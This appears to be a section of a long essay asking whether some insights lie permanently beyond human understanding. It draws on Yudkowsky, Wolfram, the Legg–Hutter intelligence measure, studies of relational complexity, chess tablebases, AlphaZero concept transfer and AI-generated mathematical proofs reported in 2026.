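### Yudkowsky on brains of sufficient size and design

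In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he thinks that understanding some insights requires a brain of sufficient size and design, that human brains are not the maximum, and that there is probably no maximum. He notes that Egan seems to believe the reverse, but says the topic is too deep to pursue there. He raises it while discussing whether people who lived for an extremely long time would run out of interesting things to do. He had been horrified by a character in Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to enjoy carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them.

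One of his examples is Rubik's Cube. As a child he spent months on a cube that turned out to be unsolvable, because someone had taken it apart and put it back together wrongly. A cube with just two pieces swapped, for example, can't be solved. Each quarter turn moves four corner pieces round in a ring and four edge pieces round in another. Moving four pieces round in a ring takes three swaps, so every turn amounts to six. Any sequence of turns therefore amounts to an even number of swaps, so it can't undo just one.

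A machine could establish the same thing by going through all 43 quintillion positions reachable from a solved cube and not finding that one. Checking its work would verify the result, but the argument about even numbers shows *why* it is true and applies to other puzzles too. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could teach this argument to a chimpanzee. He is probably right, but Egan would expect the same, as with Urban's chimpanzees. If all such insights need some minimum kind of brain, the human brain may already be enough.

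Yudkowsky also argues from mathematics that deep insights never run out. The *Busy Beaver* problem asks how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before stopping. With one, two, three and four states, the longest runs are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. With five it is 47,176,870, which was still a conjecture when Yudkowsky wrote. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. No program can calculate the answer for every number of states. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any machine for the maximum number of steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that larger machines keep doing new things that no earlier insight covers.

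He calls the argument suggestive, not conclusive. The argument makes it plausible that there is always more to learn, but not that any of it is beyond human understanding. He says that someone with infinite time would eventually notice each record-holding machine. A superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would have no general method for finding them either.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book, they say people can in principle understand how intelligence works. They point out that scientists and philosophers who declared something impossible to understand have usually been wrong. Many scientists once thought chemistry and physics could never explain life, and Lord Kelvin was still appealing to a "vital principle"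 in 1903. They also argue that intelligence must follow some regular pattern, because much the same genes that built brains for chipping stone axes also built brains that invented nuclear reactors.

This is compatible with *Complex Novelty*, despite the apparent conflict, because we can understand how a mind works in general without understanding everything it thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we understand all the principles behind Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM's engineers programmed by hand. Yet someone who had read every line of its code might still not see why one of its moves was good. Similarly, they say that we know what fire is and how to control it, although we can't predict which ember will fly off a log first.

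They are still in some tension. If claims that something is beyond us have so often been wrong, that counts against the 2008 claim too. The step from axes to reactors is also what Egan's threshold would lead us to expect. Yudkowsky could answer that a general ability can cover a great deal but not everything. He and Soares add that their warning doesn't depend on any of this, since a machine that nobody could understand might still kill us.

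### Wolfram's larger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram asks what would change if a brain had 100 trillion neurons instead of our 100 billion. He has long defended a *principle of computational equivalence*, which holds that above a low threshold, many kinds of systems can do computations as sophisticated as any there are. If the principle is right, a larger brain could not do a more advanced kind of computation than ours. The principle is an unproven hypothesis, but Aaronson and Egan would agree with this consequence.

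Wolfram doesn't conclude that all minds are alike, because he thinks brains spend most of their time avoiding computation. In his view, much of the world is *computationally irreducible*, meaning the only general way to find out what a system will do is to follow it step by step. But every such system also contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let us skip ahead. Brains survive by finding some of these regularities, and more are discovered as science progresses.

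A pattern from Wolfram's earlier work shows how skipping ahead works. It starts with one black cell in an endless row of white cells. In each new row, a cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the row before. We can work out how many cells are black after 100 steps without drawing all 100 rows, because whenever the number of steps is a power of two, a single black cell has turned into two, and each then develops as the first one did. Since 100 is 64 + 32 + 4, the number of black cells doubles three times, to 8. For a similar rule that Wolfram calls Rule 30, nobody knows a shortcut that gives the colour of the cell directly below the starting cell after any given number of steps.

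A larger brain might hold many more regularities in mind at once. Wolfram estimates that a human language has about 30,000 common words, and suggests that such a brain might use millions. Artificial neural networks can already contain millions of what he calls "emergent concepts", most of which have no name in any human language. He leaves open whether these concepts would be useful outside the network that formed them.

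A mind isn't in a strict tier just because it has more concepts than we do. We might be able to learn any one of its million words, as we could learn the doubling pattern, even if nobody could learn them all. The harder case is a regularity we could see only by holding many things in mind at once. Harald Striepe, another commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan*, objected that conscious understanding needs enough working memory to model several things at once, so it isn't like carrying out one step after another. Wolfram puts human working memory at five to seven "chunks".

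People work around this limit by making the chunks bigger. Hardly anyone can remember 149217761945 after one glance, but it is easy to remember as the dates 1492, 1776 and 1945. Mathematicians do the same when they name a complicated object and reason about it as a single thing. This works when the details inside one chunk don't matter much to the others. An explanation that depended on the details of a thousand parts all affecting one another might not divide into chunks that a person could manage. A notebook would preserve every detail, but the person could still consider only a few at a time. Nobody has shown whether important explanations of this kind exist.

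Wolfram also considers a larger change. Dogs can learn separate words such as "sit" and "fetch", but humans can combine words into endlessly many sentences. A larger brain might need a fundamentally richer kind of language, and its activity might look to us like irreducible computation with no pattern we could use. But he thinks such a brain would have to rely on regularities, as ours does, and that the theory of computation may let us talk meaningfully about what it could do.

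## Can minds be ranked at all?

People who believe in a tier of minds above humans and people who deny it both assume that one mind can rank higher than another. Two computer scientists have tried to define this ranking exactly, with a formula that puts every possible mind on a single scale.

### One number for every mind

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter arrived at it after surveying some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). An *agent* is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. An *environment* is anything that responds to those actions with something to observe and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples,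 a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward.

Their formula for an agent's intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its intelligence.
- *μ* is an environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never total more than 1.
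- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

Each extra digit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. If chess takes ten more digits to describe than draughts, chess counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8, most of us expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

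The formula gives every agent one number, so for any two agents, either one is more intelligent or they tie. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, gets the highest score. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, and suggest that we might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, since no program can work out *K* for every environment.

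### The order depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or what Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine* that runs it. Switching to another universal machine changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of digits, because one machine can run the other's programs with a translator. But adding or removing a single digit halves or doubles a weight, so even a small change in length can change the ranking.

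Suppose one agent earns the full reward in a maze and nothing in a card game, another does the reverse, and they do equally well everywhere else. If a machine needs three digits to describe the maze and five to describe the card game, the maze counts for 1/8 and the card game for 1/32, so the first agent is more intelligent. If another machine needs five digits for the maze and three for the card game, the weights swap and the second agent is more intelligent.

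Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much a badly chosen machine can matter. They describe an environment in which an agent starts by pressing one of two buttons. The right one gives full reward forever and the other gives none. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that presses the right button then scores above 0.999, and every agent that presses the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. On some reference machines, AIXI scores close to zero if it was designed for a different one. On others, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

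These machines are contrived, and a defender of the formula would want to allow only natural ones. But Leike and Hutter point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". We could require that a short program let some standard machine simulate ours, but then we would have to choose the standard machine.

Even with a natural machine, another difficulty would remain. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with programs of 100 digits or fewer, although almost all environments need longer ones. A mind that surpassed us only on very complex problems would therefore score hardly any higher than we do. The paper uses the score's dependence on short programs as a reason to look for other ways of comparing agents.

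Even if everyone agreed on a machine, we couldn't find tiers in the scores. If one agent scores 0.7 and another 0.8, we can't tell whether the first could learn everything the second understands. Similarly, we can't learn from a temperature scale that lead melts at 327 °C; someone had to heat some lead to find out. Leike and Hutter's two buttons create a large gap in the scores, but the agents on either side of it may differ only in which button they press first. Leike and Hutter also show that an agent can score as close as we like to AIXI, a perfect reasoner, without doing any reasoning, by looking up AIXI's actions in a long enough list.

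### When neither mind is higher

Legg and Hutter's scores form a *total order*, in which we can compare any two minds. In a *partial order*, we can compare some pairs but not others. Suppose we score three minds on three abilities:

| Mind | Memory | Spatial reasoning | Language | Sum | Sum if memory counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 21 |
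| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 36 |

If we add up the scores, B ranks above A, but if memory counts double, A ranks above B. Without a reason to prefer one set of weights, we can't rank A and B. C comes first whatever weights we use, because it *dominates* the others: it is at least as good as they are at everything and better at something. Turing's machines with stronger and stronger oracles are ordered this way, since each can do everything the weaker ones can and more.

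A strict tier requires both dominance and a gap in understanding that learning could never close. If A could raise its spatial reasoning from 2 to 9 by taking a course, C's lead would be only temporary. Even without tiers, two minds that we can't rank might each have thoughts the other can't understand.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all environments that a computer could simulate. If two agents ever act differently, some environment will lead them to that point and then reward only the weaker agent's action. For example, a beginner would at first earn more than Kasparov in a version of chess that paid players for losing their queen early. Kasparov could catch up once he noticed the rule, unless the game paid only for the first such mistake.

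This result is about rewards, though, and Kasparov would still understand chess better than the beginner. To be in a higher tier, a mind has to dominate in what it can *understand*. We also have to decide what counts as understanding. If it includes knowing what it is like to be a bat, humans don't dominate bats, so tiers make more sense if we count only explanations.

### The case against a single scale

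In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is made up of many abilities that vary separately. He asks how we would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects AI systems to think in ways that exist nowhere in nature, and would rather call them alien than superhuman.

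But if one mind were better than another at everything, it would clearly be smarter, however we weighted their abilities. Kelly therefore also needs to show that no machine will be better than us at everything. His main reason is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. He adds that machines as a group can outdo us at physical tasks, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

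Trade-offs limit what engineers can do with given resources. With better components, they can often improve everything at once. Egan's 2008 iMac, for example, was faster than his 1988 Amiga and had more memory. To dominate us, a machine would only have to beat humans, not every specialised machine, and it could use specialised programs itself, as we use calculators. Kelly's point about physical tasks describes what engineers had built by 2017, but doesn't show what they could build.

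The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more cautious case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give a very different figure. They also point out that few environments suit humans, since nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

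People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single IQ score can summarise their results fairly well. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can learn little about other kinds of mind from a correlation within one species. Some language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but it doesn't follow that they have the other abilities we would expect of a person with the same score.

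Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, even though the mistakes look stupid to us. Humans have no intuition for these features, but Ilyas's team could still detect and study them.

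Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI systems with uneven abilities are much more likely than a system that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task, though they don't claim that such a system is impossible. Their argument is conceptual, with no new measurements. They mention weaknesses such as difficulty interpreting everyday scenes and poor manual dexterity, but weaknesses in today's systems may not last.

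A machine can also have very uneven abilities and still surpass us in all of them. Suppose humans score (5, 5, 5) on three abilities and a machine scores (9, 3, 6). If its successor scores (13, 7, 10), its abilities are just as uneven, but it now beats us at all three. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good reasons to expect unevenness, but to rule this out they would also need to show that some of a machine's weakest abilities will stay below ours. They think some probably will as long as brains and computers have such different designs, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

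### How many variables can people relate at once?

A machine that beat us at everything still wouldn't be in a strict tier if we could eventually understand all its thoughts. The ability to relate several things at once might create a more lasting gap. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) measures the difficulty of reasoning by how many variables a person has to consider together.

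"Anna is taller than Ben" relates two people. If we also know that Ben is taller than Carl, we can work out that Anna is taller than Carl, but we have to relate all three people to do it. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. A mind that could relate ten might find our reasoning as limited as we find a small child's.

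Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested where the limit lies. They showed 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science bar charts of invented data on everyday topics. The participants, who had experience with this kind of data, chose the wording that made a description match the chart.

One of the topics was cakes. A chart with two variables might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. With a third variable, the difference between carrot and chocolate might be larger for iced cakes than for plain ones. A fourth variable would change the size of that effect, and so on. The researchers compared one three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems, so that participants had about the same amount to read and the same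 number of bars to look at. They compared one four-variable problem with a pair of three-variable problems in the same way.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. Participants' confidence also dropped as the problems became more complex (University of Queensland, 2005).

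This is striking because the participants were experts, but the experiment was small and used only one kind of task. Later researchers have questioned both the number and what it measures. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare a theory that people can hold four units in mind with another that puts the limit at seven, and ask whether the answer depends on what counts as a unit. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that a task can also be demanding because people have to remember things for later, even unrelated things.

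*The Triadic Roots of Human Cognition* places the important step lower, between two elements and three. In experiments with musical harmonies and images, people found three elements much more complex than two, but adding a fourth or fifth rarely made a significant difference. If the same is true of reasoning, humans have already taken the largest step. But judging how complex a chord sounds is very different from working out how five variables interact.

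Other evidence supports Halford's emphasis on relations. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, usually by giving another word from the same list, which shows that they remembered the words they had seen but forgot where each one went.

### Can chunks and paper remove the limit?

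People can make a complex problem manageable by splitting it into steps, or by combining several variables into one chunk, as they do when they remember twelve digits as three dates. *Planning Following Stroke* points out that chunks have a drawback. For example, speed depends on distance and time, but a driver can read it from a dial as a single number. To work out how her speed would change if the same journey took twice as long, she has to think about distance and time separately again.

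Halford and colleagues chose problems that are hard to split up mentally, but anyone can split them up on paper. Five variables with two values each give 32 bars. We can subtract each frozen cake's score from the score of the matching fresh one, which leaves 16 differences. We then subtract the chocolate differences from the carrot ones, which leaves eight, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, and the last number measures how strongly all five variables interact. A child who can subtract could do this without understanding the result.

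Writing the numbers down may therefore help with memory more than with understanding. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, distinguish how many items we can keep in mind from how many relations we can keep in mind while reasoning, and propose that the two limits are connected. A notebook removes only the first limit, but chunks help with the second, because once we think of "the preference for fresh cake" as one thing, we can ask what affects it. We can then treat the answer as a chunk too.

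A relation can depend on every variable at once, and so seem hard to split up, yet still be easy to understand one step at a time. Suppose a light has five switches, and flipping any of them turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on. If we know the positions of only four switches, we can't tell whether the light is on. But if the light is off when all the switches are down, we can count the switches that are up, and the light is on whenever the number is odd. We can also see why, since each flip changes the light and also changes the count from odd to even or the reverse.

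Engineers can build any relation among a finite number of switches from simple parts that each combine two signals, although the signals between the parts might not mean anything to us. Even a greater mind would find no pattern in a randomly chosen relation among 30 switches. A relation that only a greater mind could grasp would need a pattern that it could see by considering all 30 switches together, but that we could never reach through smaller steps that made sense to us. Halford's experiment stopped at five variables, and we can't tell from it whether such patterns exist.

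## What superhuman machines have shown, 2012 to 2026

Computers have solved every chess ending with seven pieces, all of which can affect one another at once. This lets us compare what people can look up about these endings with what they understand.

### Chess endings that nobody can explain

An endgame *tablebase* lists every position that a given set of pieces can form, with the result of perfect play from each. A program builds it backwards. To find White's wins, it starts with all the positions in which White has given checkmate. It adds the positions from which White can give mate in one move, then those in which every move open to Black leads to a position already on the list, and so on. When there is nothing left to add, the list contains every position from which White can force a win. The number of possible positions grows from about 40,000 for a king and queen against a king to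 about 420 trillion for seven pieces. The first complete set of seven-piece tables came out in 2012.

Those tables contain a forced mate in 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). White turns a pawn into a knight after six moves, then needs more than 500 moves to beat a rook, bishop and knight with a queen and knight. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky later searched endgames with eight pieces and found a position in which White needs 584 moves to force a capture that leaves a simpler win. Mate takes at least that long, so this is the longest forced win anyone has found. Neither win would count in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

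Anyone with the tables can verify one of these moves by looking up the positions that follow it. But for most of the 549 moves, the pieces seem to move around the board without making progress, and a grandmaster understands these moves little better than a beginner does.

People have learned some of the shorter endings. A queen needs at most a little over 30 moves to beat a rook. In 1978 the programmer Ken Thompson challenged the American champion Walter Browne to do it against Belle, a chess computer that defended with a tablebase. Browne failed to win within the limit set by the fifty-move rule. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

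Experts had also believed since 1851 that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress, until the tables showed that the bishops generally win. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won, and that the tables had otherwise made little difference to how grandmasters play.

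The tables have also corrected expert opinion about famous games. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship, only one move, a bishop move into the corner, would have saved Garry Kasparov against Anatoly Karpov. Lichess' *Op1* says it took about thirty years to establish this conclusively. The same article describes a 1976 game that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew, although the tables show that White was winning. It calls the win tricky even with a chess engine.

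Tablebases therefore give us verification and a perfect model of these endings, but we understand only the simpler ones. This is poor evidence that the others are permanently beyond us. The 549-move win may follow a strategy that nobody has spotted yet, or it may have no explanation shorter than the list of positions, in which case a greater mind couldn't understand it either. A tablebase also doesn't understand these endings better than we do, because it stores results without the reasons for them.

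### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, developed its own approach to chess by starting with only the rules and playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its neural network and found many, although it had never seen a human game. So at least part of what it had learned was already familiar to chess players.

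In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it looks ahead along several lines of play, and its network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lines it preferred with those it rejected, and searched for weights for the numbers that gave the preferred lines a higher total.

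Suppose there were only two numbers, averaging 5 and 2 along a preferred line but 3 and 4 along a rejected one. Subtracting the second from the first gives 3 for the preferred line and −1 for the rejected one. If the same subtraction also separates good lines from bad ones in many other positions, it may correspond to a concept the program uses. The researchers didn't need to know beforehand what the concept was.

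The researchers kept only concepts that passed two tests. A concept was *teachable* if another network, after training on examples of it, chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. It was *novel* if it was better explained by patterns in the numbers AlphaZero's network computes for its own games than by patterns in those it computes for human games.

The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve some chess puzzles alone, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. Schut and her colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may know things that humans don't yet know but can understand.

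The players had to find good moves in positions they had not seen, which is part of what we mean by grasp. But four people is a very small sample, and the researchers had no untaught group for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles or to AlphaZero's general style. A player can also choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason.

The teachability test matters even more for the question of tiers, because the researchers had already discarded whatever their student network couldn't learn. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the study, describes the method as finding "novel yet teachable concepts". The grandmasters' success therefore can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows. We also can't conclude that people couldn't learn the discarded concepts,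 because nobody tried to teach them to a person. The study is good evidence that a machine can be far stronger than the best human players and still have new ideas that those players can learn.

### A machine's proof that experts could digest

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the answer is five, because two equilateral triangles that share a side have five sides in total.

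For large numbers of points, square grids are a good way to get many pairs exactly one unit apart. Suppose neighbouring points in a row or column are 1/5 of a unit apart. From a point well inside the grid, we can reach another one unit away by going five steps in any of the four directions along its row or column. We can also go three steps one way and four at right angles to it, because 3² + 4² = 5², and there are eight ways to do that. Each inner point therefore has 12 others one unit away. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid of *n* points has about 6*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each inner point has 36 others at that distance, and there are about 18*n* pairs.

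Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this. Under his conjecture, every large enough set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^1.01 pairs, and the same holds for any other exponent greater than 1. The model proved that, for some fixed ε greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published what they call a "digested" version of the proof, which is shorter and somewhat more general. Their worked example gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so small that *n*^ε does not reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Any ε above 0 still refutes the conjecture.

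The grid helps explain how the proof works. Its points correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and each way of moving one unit corresponds to a number of length 1, such as 3/5 + 4*i*/5. The model used larger number systems, which have many more numbers of length 1. The points then form a grid in many dimensions, and the proof projects those within a limited region onto the plane. Alon and colleagues say that a new ingredient was to let the number systems grow without limit. Mathematicians had already used the tools for building such systems on other problems, including the design of error-correcting codes.

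After reading the proof, one of the nine mathematicians, Will Sawin, saw that a single prime number could replace the several the model had used. The group also found another part of the argument "unnecessarily subtle". People who had only checked that each line followed from the one before could not have made these changes. The nine mathematicians understood the proof as well as verifying it, so it is not evidence of a permanent barrier to human understanding. Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, but they recognized the techniques in the proof when they saw it.

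### Navier–Stokes and the half-hour explanation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of mathematics' best-known open problems was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the speed can become infinite. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches more and more. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the 166-page text in 88 hours, together with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

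When Gamburd wrote, soon after the release, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole text. He complains that it answered the question without anyone having seen *why* the answer is true. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that to understand a theory, we need to know why a route was chosen as well as that nothing blocks it; a Lean check shows only that nothing blocks it.

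Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year on the same problem, also with help from a machine and a Lean proof. According to Gamburd, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. That was not enough time for Tao to verify the work, but he could learn the strategy. We can therefore begin to understand a proof we haven't verified, because anyone who knows its strategy can ask where else it might work.

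This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's proof, because Buckmaster had worked for a year before giving his half-hour explanation, and nobody had yet spent a year on the 166 pages. The proof also built on several years of research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing similar flows by hand for the simpler equations of an ideal fluid. Gamburd himself thinks people can presumably still read OpenAI's proof. The September result shows that a machine can produce a verified proof faster than people can absorb it, but it isn't evidence that they never will.

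### From the October results to the Riemann hypothesis

In October OpenAI released hundreds of results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results, while other reports count 722 papers. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that OpenAI or its authors have since withdrawn some papers because of mistakes, but doesn't identify them. We therefore can't treat the whole release as verified, let alone understood.

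One of the October results was the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of a famous conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. Riemann thought that the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately we can estimate the number of primes. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If Riemann was right, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we are counting up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000. The weaker hypothesis allows zeros off the line but keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

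On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had already found the October result astonishing. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, that this one was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Alpöge released a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics gives the length as 250,000 pages, but according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that figure was a joke, and Alpöge apologised for it.

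To trust a Lean proof, we need to know that every step is valid and that the last line states what we think it does. If someone defined primes in a way that left out 2, a valid proof could establish that every prime is odd. The day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both points for the original hypothesis. Two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs then checked the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Alpöge also claims a more general version of the theorem.

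By December the proof was therefore about as well verified as a proof can be when no person has read all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Alpöge suggested which approaches to try, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. He says he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics, especially higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetrical functions (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he did not fully understand (bdnews24, *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician*, 2026). James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for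 his work on primes, said that no human yet fully understood it.

Alpöge has promised a proper explanation, and other researchers have started to turn the code into shorter accounts that specialists can follow. A month is far too little time to judge whether the code will always be beyond human understanding. The nine mathematicians digested the unit distance proof as quickly as they did only because they were familiar with existing theory and the text was much shorter.

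People may also come to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding Claude's proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page draft of a different proof, which he had worked on for nearly twelve years without AI. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible, and mathematicians are still going through it. If it holds up, the theorem is clearly within human grasp, though Claude's reasons for it might still not be. Similarly, a lower angel in Aquinas's hierarchy might know the same truth as a higher one but never see it in the same way.

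### Unread, hard to read and unreadable

The fact that nobody has read a proof doesn't mean that nobody could. Someone reading one line of Lean a minute for eight hours every day would need about three and a half years for the 616,000 lines of OpenAI's proof and 97 years for the 17 million lines of Alpöge's. At ten seconds a line, the longer proof would take 16 years.

The length of the code also exaggerates how much there is to understand. A proof checker needs every small step that a mathematician would skip. In *Principia Mathematica*, published from 1910, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed more than 300 pages to get close to proving that 1 + 1 = 2, a fact that anyone who can read the book already understands. We don't yet know how many pages a mathematician would need to explain the 17 million lines.

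People can also grasp the strategy of a proof that is too tedious to read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one. Appel and Haken showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. The computer helped to check that a map containing any of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no such map at all. According to Gamburd, Haken said the computer could print the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" We can follow the reasoning without going through all the arrangements.

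Gamburd expects machines to produce *unreadable* proofs, which no human could make sense of in a lifetime. Such proofs would be too strange, cover too many cases or have too many interconnections. He reasons that companies train their models to write proofs that pass a proof checker, which accepts a baffling proof as readily as a clear one. His prediction is plausible, but he does not claim that OpenAI's proof is unreadable, and a proof that no human could understand in a lifetime is not necessarily beyond human understanding permanently.

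Even a theorem with no short proof may be easy to understand. In 1936 Gödel showed that adding stronger assumptions can make some proofs much shorter. For a fixed set of axioms, we can construct a statement that amounts to "This statement has no proof from these axioms of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, the axioms would have proved something false. So if we trust the axioms, we can see in a few lines that the statement is true. A proof from the axioms also exists, because we could list every shorter text and confirm that none proves the statement. But that proof would have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. No human could read it, but we can still understand why the statement is true, because we can reason *about* the axioms as well as from them.

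Other theorems may have long proofs that nobody can replace with an insight like this. To be evidence of a strict tier, such a theorem would need an explanation that unifies its many cases and that only a greater mind could grasp. None of the 2026 proofs has shown that such an explanation exists.

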